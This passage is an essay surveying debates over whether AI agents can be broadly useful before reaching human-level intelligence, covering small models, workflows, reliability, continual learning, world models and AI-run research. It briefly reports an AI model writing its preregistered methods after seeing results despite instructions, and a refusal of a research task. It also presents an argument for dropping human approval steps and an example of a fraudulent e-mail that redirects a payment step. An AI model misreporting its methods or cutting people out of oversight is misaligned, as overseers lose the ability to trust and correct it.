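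He pictured each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources develops a new one to fill it. AI would gradually take over the work of extending the range of tasks, which people had to do by hand for the softbot.

Drexler held that a complete set of services, including the service of making new ones, would itself amount to general artificial intelligence, though no single agent would have to contain it. This complicates any use of his model to argue that general intelligence is unnecessary. The model does offer a gradual path to broad usefulness, because each service is useful as soon as it is built, even while the set is incomplete.

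Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services. This is about half right. Companies do sell AI as services, but a few very general language models now provide many of them, whereas Drexler expected many differently built systems.

Critics of the division premise reply that much of the value of work comes from how its parts fit together. In his letter *A dispatch from Davos* (The Batch, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a bank whose staff take an hour to give a loan preliminary approval. An agent can do it in ten minutes, but the bank gains little if it changes nothing else. It gains much more by offering customers a decision in ten minutes instead of a week, which requires changing its marketing, application forms and final review.

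Defenders can answer that people need to redesign the process only once, after which limited systems can run it thousands of times. This is a good answer for loans and invoices, but a much weaker one for a market report that a client orders once, because dividing up the job is a large part of the work.

### Small models for the parts

Belcak and colleagues (2025), a group at the chipmaker Nvidia, applied the argument to language models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent, which in 2025 covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do, because its instructions restrict it to a few kinds of request and its replies must fit a fixed format that other software can read. A small model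 trained on just those requests should therefore handle most of them.

Running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion, by their figures for delay, energy and computation. They also estimated how many of the model calls in three open-source agents a specialised small model could take over:

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work left to a large model |
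|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with agents as managers and engineers | 60% | Software architecture, adaptive planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations |
| Cradle | Operates programs from screenshots | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

If a share s of the calls moves to a model that is k times cheaper, and all calls cost the same to begin with, the new cost as a fraction of the old is

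(1 − s) + s/k

For MetaGPT, with k = 20, the bill would be 0.4 + 0.03, or 43% of the original. Making the small model even cheaper would hardly help, because the remaining 40% of calls account for most of the bill. The researchers judged the shares by looking at how each agent works and ran no trial to confirm them.

The paper also describes how to make the switch to small models. A developer records the calls an agent makes in ordinary use, removes private data, groups similar requests, and trains a small, cheaper model on each group. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough.

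The usual objection is that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, so it will do better at any task, however narrow. Belcak and colleagues reply that further training can bring a small model up to the required standard on one task, and that a deep understanding of language adds little once the agent has split a problem into simple requests. They are less sure about a second objection, that large data centres may run big models so efficiently that small ones no longer save money.

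Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the idea on a working home-automation system that uses AI models to sort requests, classify them further, choose commands for devices, plan automations, and write code for them. The researchers gave nine models 280 cases based on the real devices in a house and an office. On four of the five tasks, the best model they ran on their own hardware did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5, a large model they paid to use over the internet. It did clearly worse only at writing code, where it got 40 of 50 cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got all 50.

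The expensive calls were also mostly the easier ones. Choosing device commands accounted for 81% of the spending on the paid models, because each request included a list of every device in the building. In a live trial, using the large model only for planning and code gave 39 successes in 43 cases. Using it for everything gave the same number of successes but cost three and a half times as much.

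This supports the Nvidia group's general point better than it supports their definition of "small". The best local model had 26 billion parameters, although it used only about four billion at a time. The models with roughly two to four billion parameters got between 53% and 79% of cases right, compared with 91% for the best local model and 95% for Sonnet 5.

Small models also do much worse when they have to run the whole agent. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), researchers tested agents on 40 tasks with several versions of the same written procedure. Replacing a small model with a large one raised the success rate by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points, far more than any rewrite of the procedure.

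### Who divides the work

Ordinary software can often join the parts, and professional agent developers recommend it. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote Anthropic's *Building effective agents* in December 2024, after the company had worked with dozens of teams. They advise developers to find the simplest solution that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared model call. If that falls short, they suggest a workflow, because its behaviour is more predictable than an agent's.

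The laundry could build nearly all of its dispute system from the patterns Schluntz and Zhang describe. "Routing" sorts incoming e-mails and handles each kind separately, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one. "Prompt chaining" passes the result of one step to the next, and the programmer can add a check between them, for instance that the invoice number exists. With "voting", the program runs the same question several times and compares the answers. Schluntz and Zhang reserve agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path. They warn that an agent's freedom brings higher costs and the risk of compounding errors.

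In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, Ng (2024) made a related case for arranging model calls well instead of waiting for a better model. Ng reported that the older GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1% of a set of short programming problems when it could work in repeated steps, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4 answering in one go.

The most serious objection to this view is that dividing up the work may require general intelligence. A workflow can run on parts of modest ability because a programmer has already understood the job, foreseen the cases and decided what each part should do. An agent given an unfamiliar job has to do all of this itself. The Nvidia group's estimates support this objection, since the group left planning and error handling to large models.

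An experiment from November 2026 offers some support to both sides. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol run long programming tasks and delegate searches, file reading and test runs to a small model. Sol did the main coding and read every report that came back. Working alone, it solved 29 of 50 tasks at $2.11 each. With a helper of 27 billion parameters it again solved 29, and its own cost fell to $0.70 per task. Results were just as good with a helper of only two billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, with 30 tasks solved at $0.71 each. The typical task took 38 minutes with the larger helper instead of 25.

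On 30 of the same tasks, the larger helper solved five without Sol and the smaller one solved none. The choice of what to delegate also mattered. When Gu and Lin left out a short instruction telling Sol which work to hand over and which to keep, the team with the smaller helper solved only 22 tasks. So most of the routine work needed little intelligence, but dividing it up and judging the results needed a lot.

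One reply is that a system can sometimes work without dividing tasks cleverly. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) simulates a system in which a small model tries every programming task first and a large one takes over if time runs out, so nobody has to judge in advance which tasks are hard. The system solved as many tasks as the large model alone and used 16–18% less computing time, a much smaller saving than delegation achieved.

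Another reply is that the coordinator can be fairly small. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), teams built from an 8-billion-parameter model were about as accurate as much larger models working alone. They also answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 32.9 for a single 32-billion-parameter model. The task was answering questions with the help of tools, which is much easier to divide than a long programming project.

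The better reply is to concede that a strong model may have to lead on unfamiliar work, but such a model is still not a human-level general intelligence. Sol, for example, can divide up a programming task but can't learn a job over six months as a clerk does. The premise that a modest model can join the parts then holds for familiar, repeated work. For other work, the view depends on how well the leading models can plan.

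### Noticing the exception

If the hotel's e-mail ended with a request to pay the credit into a new bank account, a clerk would probably suspect fraud. The system in the table extracts only an invoice number, an amount and a reason, so it would either drop the request or pass it to the payment step as an ordinary detail. This might happen even with all nine steps working as designed. Jadav and Stephenson accept that someone must prepare an agent for exceptions and obstacles, but nobody can prepare it for all of them.

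The home-automation study by Kasnesis and colleagues shows how badly small models can do here. It included requests for devices that the building did not have, where the right response was to do nothing. One model with about two billion parameters sent a command anyway in 87% of these cases. An even smaller model never sent a command at all, so it handled these requests correctly but failed all the requests that could be carried out. A large model also made a mistake of this kind in the live trial. A user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the door opened, but the home had no door sensor. The version that used the large model throughout switched on every light in the house, while the cheaper versions replied that there was no sensor.

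Defenders answer that an agent only has to recognise that a case is unusual and pass it on, which is easier than resolving it. Suppose a laundry has 1,000 disputes in a year, 50 of them unusual. If a model catches 80% of the unusual ones and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones, people handle 40 + 95 = 135 cases instead of 1,000, and ten unusual ones slip through. That is worthwhile if each miss costs the laundry a few pounds, but not if a single miss sends £50,000 to a thief. The firm can add a rule that any change of bank details goes to a person, as many firms already do for their human clerks. But firms usually add such rules only after the first loss, so in work that keeps producing new kinds of exception, the newest kind will always lack a rule.

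Easy checks are meant to catch the errors that get through, but the easiest ones test only the form of an output. In the home-automation study, a program could easily have confirmed that each command named a real device. Of the 70 commands that models sent in response to impossible requests, 53 would have passed this check because they named a real device, though the wrong one. Checking the sum in step 8 has the same weakness, since £1,000 is the correct amount even if it goes to the wrong account.

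Defenders of this view propose starting with work whose results are easy to judge. Schluntz and Zhang single out programming and customer support, where some companies charge only when the customer's problem has been solved. Even in programming, they want a person to review the code, because it can pass its tests and still not suit the wider system. Whether the agent saves anything then depends on how much that review costs.

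## The view that broad usefulness must wait for higher intelligence

The view that agents cannot be broadly useful until machines become more intelligent rests on a comparison with employees. A firm checks nearly everything a new clerk does in the first month and much less by the end of the year. If an agent needed as much checking in its second year as in its first week, it would be a clever tool that somebody still had to operate.

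On this view, software is broadly useful only when people can hand it work as they would to an employee, without first describing the job in full. Employees can take on such work because they learn from correction, foresee the effects of their actions, and reason dependably about unfamiliar cases. Proponents argue that current agents do none of these things well enough, and that a better harness cannot make up the difference because its notes, rules and checks cover only what somebody thought of in advance. If this is right, broad usefulness depends on more intelligent models, and improving the harness will not bring it much closer.

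### An intern one would hire

The employee standard comes from Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" when others in the industry had called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy answered that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they would hire. He said nobody gave Claude or Codex an intern's work because they could not do it. They were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, could not operate a computer properly, and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems could be solved in about ten years, an estimate he based on intuition after some 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions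 turned out.

Part of Karpathy's evidence was nanochat, a program he had just finished that builds an entire simple imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. Coding agents had helped him little. The program trains a model on eight processors, which have to combine their results at each step. Karpathy had written his own routine for this, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component that most programmers use. They also added protection against errors he did not care about and called outdated functions. They did better with routine code and with rewriting one part in Rust. He knew Rust less well, but he had a working version and tests to compare the new code against. He blamed the failures on the agents remembering too much about how people on the internet usually write such programs.

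Some of the disagreement was about the word "agent". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post named after the interview, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he preferred a different definition from Karpathy's. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before. Someone who wants a program to repair failing tests and someone who wants a colleague can reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

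Karpathy's other argument came from self-driving cars. A truck was driving itself on roads in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and around 2014 a Waymo car gave him a faultless ride through Palo Alto. In 2025 he still considered self-driving far from finished. He called the reason a "march of nines": getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as reaching 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes as much again. If c is the work that one nine requires and ε is the failure rate, the total work is

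W = c × log₁₀(1/ε)

An agent that makes 10,000 bookings a year would get 1,000 wrong at 90% reliability (one nine), 100 at 99% (two nines) and 10 at 99.9% (three nines). If each nine took two years, the third would arrive after six years. In five years at Tesla, Karpathy's team got through two or three nines.

The rule gives more reason to doubt demonstrations than to doubt progress, since each equal amount of work removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. It is a rule of thumb from one industry, and it does not specify how long each nine takes when more people or better models do the work. A job needs more nines when a mistake can do more harm, and a long task needs more because there are more chances to go wrong. Karpathy accepted that many jobs can tolerate errors, but he put serious software in the same class as driving because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal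 records. When Patel objected that copying an agent costs far less than building another car, Karpathy agreed that purely digital work is much easier to change and spread.

He also suspected that staff in remote centres helped driverless cars more than passengers could see, and that companies had therefore moved the driver out of the car without eliminating the job. He stressed that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. The same suspicion easily applies to agents, because a person may be correcting the output of an agent that seems to work alone.

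### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) had himself argued from the models' limited ability to learn a few months earlier, in June. He disagreed with people who said that existing systems would change the economy more than the internet had, even if AI progress stopped. He wrote that large companies were holding back because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of language models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small post-production tools for his podcast, and he attributed the difficulty to abilities the models lacked, mainly continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job.

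Suppose a new editor cuts a long pause from an interview and the host asks for it back. After a few months and many such remarks, the editor knows without asking which pauses the host likes. A harness could store a note such as "keep pauses after a surprising answer", which would help, but neither the host nor the editor could write down everything the editor has learned. A harness can store only what someone, or the model itself, can put into words, and this limit is the best support for the claim that better software cannot supply the missing faculty.

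Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued from the AI companies' conduct that models were not about to learn as people do. If they were, most of the effort going into practice environments would be wasted, yet the companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The inference is reasonable, though a company might train its models this way simply because customers want the skills now.

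In the October interview, Patel had also suggested to Karpathy that models might learn to keep what matters if developers trained them over many sessions at a time. Karpathy doubted it, because a model begins every session where it began the last. A person seems to work the day's events into the brain during sleep, and he knew of nothing equivalent in language models. But he could imagine giving each user a small set of extra parameters that changed with experience.

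Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the gap probably does not matter. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a post on the blog thezvi (2026), reports that he told Patel in February 2026 that learning within the context window would fall between a person's short-term and long-term learning. The blog's writer added that even a model that learned on the job would lose its lessons when a new version replaced it a couple of months later. An employer might see that as another reason to prefer a person.

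### Foreseeing what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that agents lack something more basic. In April 2026 he told an audience that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, which makes acting at all a bad idea and perhaps a dangerous one, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. His slides, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrast two ways to build an agent. One way goes straight from the situation s to an action a:

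a = π(s)

LeCun holds that agents based on language models work like this. The other way uses a world model, f, which predicts the situation that would follow from an action the agent has only imagined:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

By applying f repeatedly, the agent can try out whole sequences of actions before doing anything. It then picks the sequence that minimises

C_task(ŝ_final) + Σ C_guard(ŝₜ)

C_task measures how far the predicted end is from the goal, and C_guard adds a penalty wherever the plan would break a safety limit. An agent booking the trip to Boston would predict that paying for a non-refundable room might leave the traveller with a room and no flight, so it would score that plan badly before paying for anything. The model would need to predict only facts that affect the plan, such as whether the traveller can cancel, rather than every detail of the hotel. The agent would also plan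 at several levels. In LeCun's example of a journey from his New York office to Paris, going to the airport is part of the high-level plan, and finding a taxi is part of a lower-level one.

He attributes the gap to the data language models learn from. By his estimate, a model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of text, or 90 terabytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which some two million nerve fibres from the eyes have each carried roughly one byte a second, or 110 terabytes in total. That is slightly more data than the model receives, and it is visual rather than text. The comparison is suggestive at best, because neighbouring nerve fibres carry much the same signal and counting bytes therefore overstates what the child takes in.

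LeCun overstates the limits of present agents. His slides describe them as unable to reason or imagine the effects of their actions, but a model can write, before it acts, that deleting one file will break another. Its predictions may be inaccurate, so what matters is how inaccurate they are. In software, an agent can often try a change on a copy instead of predicting the result, much as the agent in the hotel-booking project learned about 31-day months by running the tests. Neither option helps much once the agent has sent an e-mail or bought a nonrefundable fare.

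His later statements concede some of this. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk in Seoul that October, LeCun said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much less predictable. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he said language models would never manage even everyday things that take a little common sense and planning, and that a system that predicts consequences was the only way to make a reliable agent. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) quotes him in Paris in September saying that such models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He has a financial interest in the question, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world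 models.

LeCun only partly supports the view that broadly useful agents must wait for AGI. In his slides, he rejects the term "AGI", arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, and gives house cats as an example of good planners. He wants agents to have a different kind of intelligence, which need not be as broad as a person's, but he does not expect it soon. At Brown, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be confident that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

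### Rules around a network

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column about a November interview with him, says that networks produce output that is plausible but sometimes false, because they do not compute what is true. A hand-written rule for subtracting dates is right for every month, whereas a network trained on examples may be right for nearly every month and fail on one without warning. Marcus therefore favours hybrids that combine neural networks with the explicit rules of ordinary programming, as he argued in a 2022 article in the magazine Nautilus.

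He now maintains that the industry has taken his advice. He told the interviewer that companies have surrounded their models with traditional software since late 2023, and that nobody wants to admit it. The column's main example is Claude Code, whose harness Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop.

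If Marcus is right that the surrounding software is the missing half, the claim that it cannot supply what models lack is hard to defend. A sceptic about neural networks can therefore be fairly hopeful about agents. But the 98.4% figure is weak evidence about where an agent's ability comes from, because much of any large program deals with permissions, errors and display, and the model's billions of parameters do not count as lines of code.

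After news in October 2026 of an incident involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that the current generation "simply cannot be trusted". He wants companies to withdraw the agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. This is mainly an argument about danger, and an unsafe agent can still be useful most of the time. LeCun thinks no better of the models but worries much less. In an interview that month with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismissed the gravest fears about AI.

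### Two changes of mind

Karpathy changed his verdict on coding agents within four months. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with a number of caveats (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited the models, which he said had become better, more tenacious and more coherent over long tasks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood reversed just as he finished explaining why everybody expected AGI later, and he uses Karpathy as an example.

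In October Karpathy had asked for an intern that could see, use a computer and remember instructions. In February he described software that could get through large programming jobs, which an agent can do without remembering any of it the next day, so he was not announcing that the intern had arrived. The speed of the change is still evidence against using the march of nines to predict timing, at least for programming, where agents went in a single winter from "not net useful" on his own project to disrupting the way programmers work. Neither verdict came with a measured failure rate, so nobody can say how many nines agents gained that winter.

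Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics was what persuaded him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and about a month before he wrote, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

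Patel reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models excel. Researchers can measure whether a new method trains a model more efficiently, so a system with great persistence and broad knowledge can try one idea after another without any deep theory. Automated researchers would then discover the learning abilities that current models lack. This reverses his view from December 2025, when he called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI.

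Patel has hardly changed his opinion of present agents. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days after the November essay, describes current AI as "worse than humans at almost everything" and rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work. He said it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His June 2025 complaint was also about post-production. He still believes that broad usefulness must wait for general learning, but he now expects general learning much sooner. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel answers that such measures exist, for example how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

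In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%. He sees too little evidence that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement for long with a fixed amount of computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

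AI could become useful before it can automate all work. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right about both this and the date of full automation, people will have well over a decade of increasingly able systems that still cannot do everything. The doubt about whether agents can be broadly useful matters most in that period.

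### Better models, still short of human level

The record of AI agents supports a link between intelligence and usefulness. AutoGPT finished very little in 2023, while agents with broadly the same parts were doing long programming jobs by early 2026. Results from ShellBench, a recent test of everyday tasks, also support the link. The choice of model generally affected results more than the choice of harness, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch report on the benchmark.

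The harness still mattered, and it mattered more for the stronger models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, so it succeeded about a third less often in the worse one. The writer of the Infobae column, who builds such systems for companies, gives the surrounding software more credit than Karpathy does. He reports that until 2025, a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of the task, forget the middle of a long job or declare it finished without checking, and that rules outside the model corrected these faults. The claim that software around a model cannot supply missing abilities is therefore too strong, although nobody has shown that it can supply all of them.

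Even if agents become more useful as they become more intelligent, they may not need human-level intelligence to be broadly useful. Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025. A few months earlier, GPT-5 had scored well below an educated adult on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues and had shown no lasting memory. At least in programming, agents became useful without the lasting memory that Karpathy and Patel had both considered essential to an employee.

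Defenders of the view can reply that programming is a special case. Tests reduce the need for foresight, the code records much of what a newcomer has to know, and programmers can restore an earlier version when something breaks. Patel adds that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding only a small part of that. This is a fair reply, but it means agents would need higher intelligence only for work that lacks these aids. The dispute would then be about how much of the economy each kind of work makes up. Defenders also have to name the missing ability beforehand. Otherwise they could say that any model that proved useful must have become intelligent enough. Karpathy's list of October 2025 did name the abilities, so events could count against part of it.

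The employee standard is open to question. Firms hire temporary staff who leave before they have learned much about the business, and an agent that starts afresh each morning with good notes might be useful in the same way. But temps bring ordinary judgement on their first day, and ShellBench suggests that agents often lack it. Its tasks involve e-mails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and attempted fraud. Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. In another, they failed to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of cases. Parents would have to keep checking the proposed calendar to catch that omission before the child was left waiting.

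## Two views that reject the choice between agents now and intelligence first

Asking whether agents can be useful before machines match human intelligence assumes that usefulness and intelligence can develop separately. Some people think they cannot, because the practice that makes agents useful also makes them more intelligent. Others think intelligence is the wrong thing to watch, because they expect agents to spread slowly whatever the software can do, as firms, customers and regulators take years to change how they work.

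### Why advice gives way to action

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent system could be extremely useful as a tool and far safer than an agent.

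The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that systems that only advise would lose to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's step takes up a share h of the time a process needs, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole by a factor of at most

1/h

If a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, the program can therefore never run more than twice as fast as it does now. If each of the laundry's disputes takes ten minutes and a manager's approval takes up two of those minutes, disputes can be settled at most five times as fast. As the software gets better at its own part, the firm gains more by dropping the approval.

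People can also become the weak point. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The rest of the argument concerns intelligence. A system that can act can choose what to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and when to look something up. Suppose a program has to find the highest price a customer will pay, somewhere between £0 and £1,000. If it can only study past sales at random prices, it needs about a thousand to get within a pound or so. If it can choose which price to try next, it can halve the range each time and finish in about ten tries. In general, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε for the first method and log(1/ε) for the second.

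Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that had never come up in human games.

Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act and only give advice, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. This assumes the agent has had enough training to learn when acting does not help. In the home-automation trial, the large model that switched on every light in the house had not learned this.

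Language models complicate the argument because they got much of their general ability from predicting existing text, which is closer to how a tool learns. Gwern was struck by how well OpenAI's GPT-3 could imitate agents after such training alone, and counts imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning. That requires a very broad definition of acting. The argument fits much better with the period since late 2024, when companies trained models on whole tasks and agents improved quickly.

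### Agents that do AI research

If AI becomes more capable by acting, the effect should be strongest in AI research, where an agent that does its job well helps improve the next model.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of that job, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

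Experts and models worked under the same conditions, and neither wrote any code. They described each experiment to a coding agent, which ran it on a single processor and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time. The measure is a ratio:

multiplier = C_expert / C_model

C is the processor time needed to reach the final score of either the best expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. Its runs cost about $280 each, and an expert's cost about $9,100.

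The trend is better evidence about whether usefulness and general ability rise together. The multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. It also closely follows the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn think the improvement may be a by-product of general progress rather than something companies train for directly.

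The quality of the models' final work has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models are reaching good answers much sooner, but their best answers aren't improving at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

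The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two older models to imitate ordinary research, where nobody supplies a clear score. The models' efficiency fell by about half, but the test covered only four tasks, too few to establish the size of the drop.

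TasteVal does not cover the choice of which problem to work on, which is difficult to test because researchers disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals and estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. AI companies do not seem to let agents make this choice. *rTaste* (2026), a study of agents that propose their own experiments, cites METR's assessment of four leading companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

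Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, nevertheless expects agents to take over AI research very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" once a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All six forecasters think AI will probably reach this level in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give AI a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

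Their main evidence is METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.

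These dates roughly agree, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it could help competitors. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed considerably. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward his date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that progress is faster than most people had expected but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

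### Ahead of experts and behind them

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked on the blog One Useful Thing whether Claude Fable 5.2 was an AGI, which he defined as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He answered "almost" and called the result "jagged AGI", a system that does some things far better or faster than an expert and falls well behind in others, often within the same task.

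In one test, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it. But the model had assumed it could easily set up the systems needed to keep the business running, and Mollick doubted it could handle all the tasks involved in sales. He stopped the test before the model took any money from customers.

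He also asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field and write a research paper on it. The model studied what happened when governments changed the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its from £12 to £50. Later records showed no matching change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little.

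Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, and it took less than an hour of his time. He had told the model to register its methods publicly before seeing any results, but it kept its plans within the project and wrote some of them after it had results. The paper grew to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

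When abilities are this uneven, no single date separates the periods before and after general intelligence. Fable 5.2 was better than many doctoral students at finding data and designing a study, but worse than any competent editor at deciding what to leave out. Agents would become useful in one kind of work after another while people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

One objection is that progress in the easiest fields may not spread to the rest. Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only AI research. People who expect a long wait have usually argued that training data is harder to collect in other fields, and METR's report does not address that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of real research tasks agents could complete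 inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the "AI 2027" scenario had projected.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) replies that if AI cannot yet do some kind of work, a company can pay people to be recorded doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This would probably succeed for work whose steps are clearly visible on a screen. The argument is less convincing for Mollick's gaps, because a recording shows which pages an editor cut, but not why or whether the cuts were right.

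### Organisations as the brake

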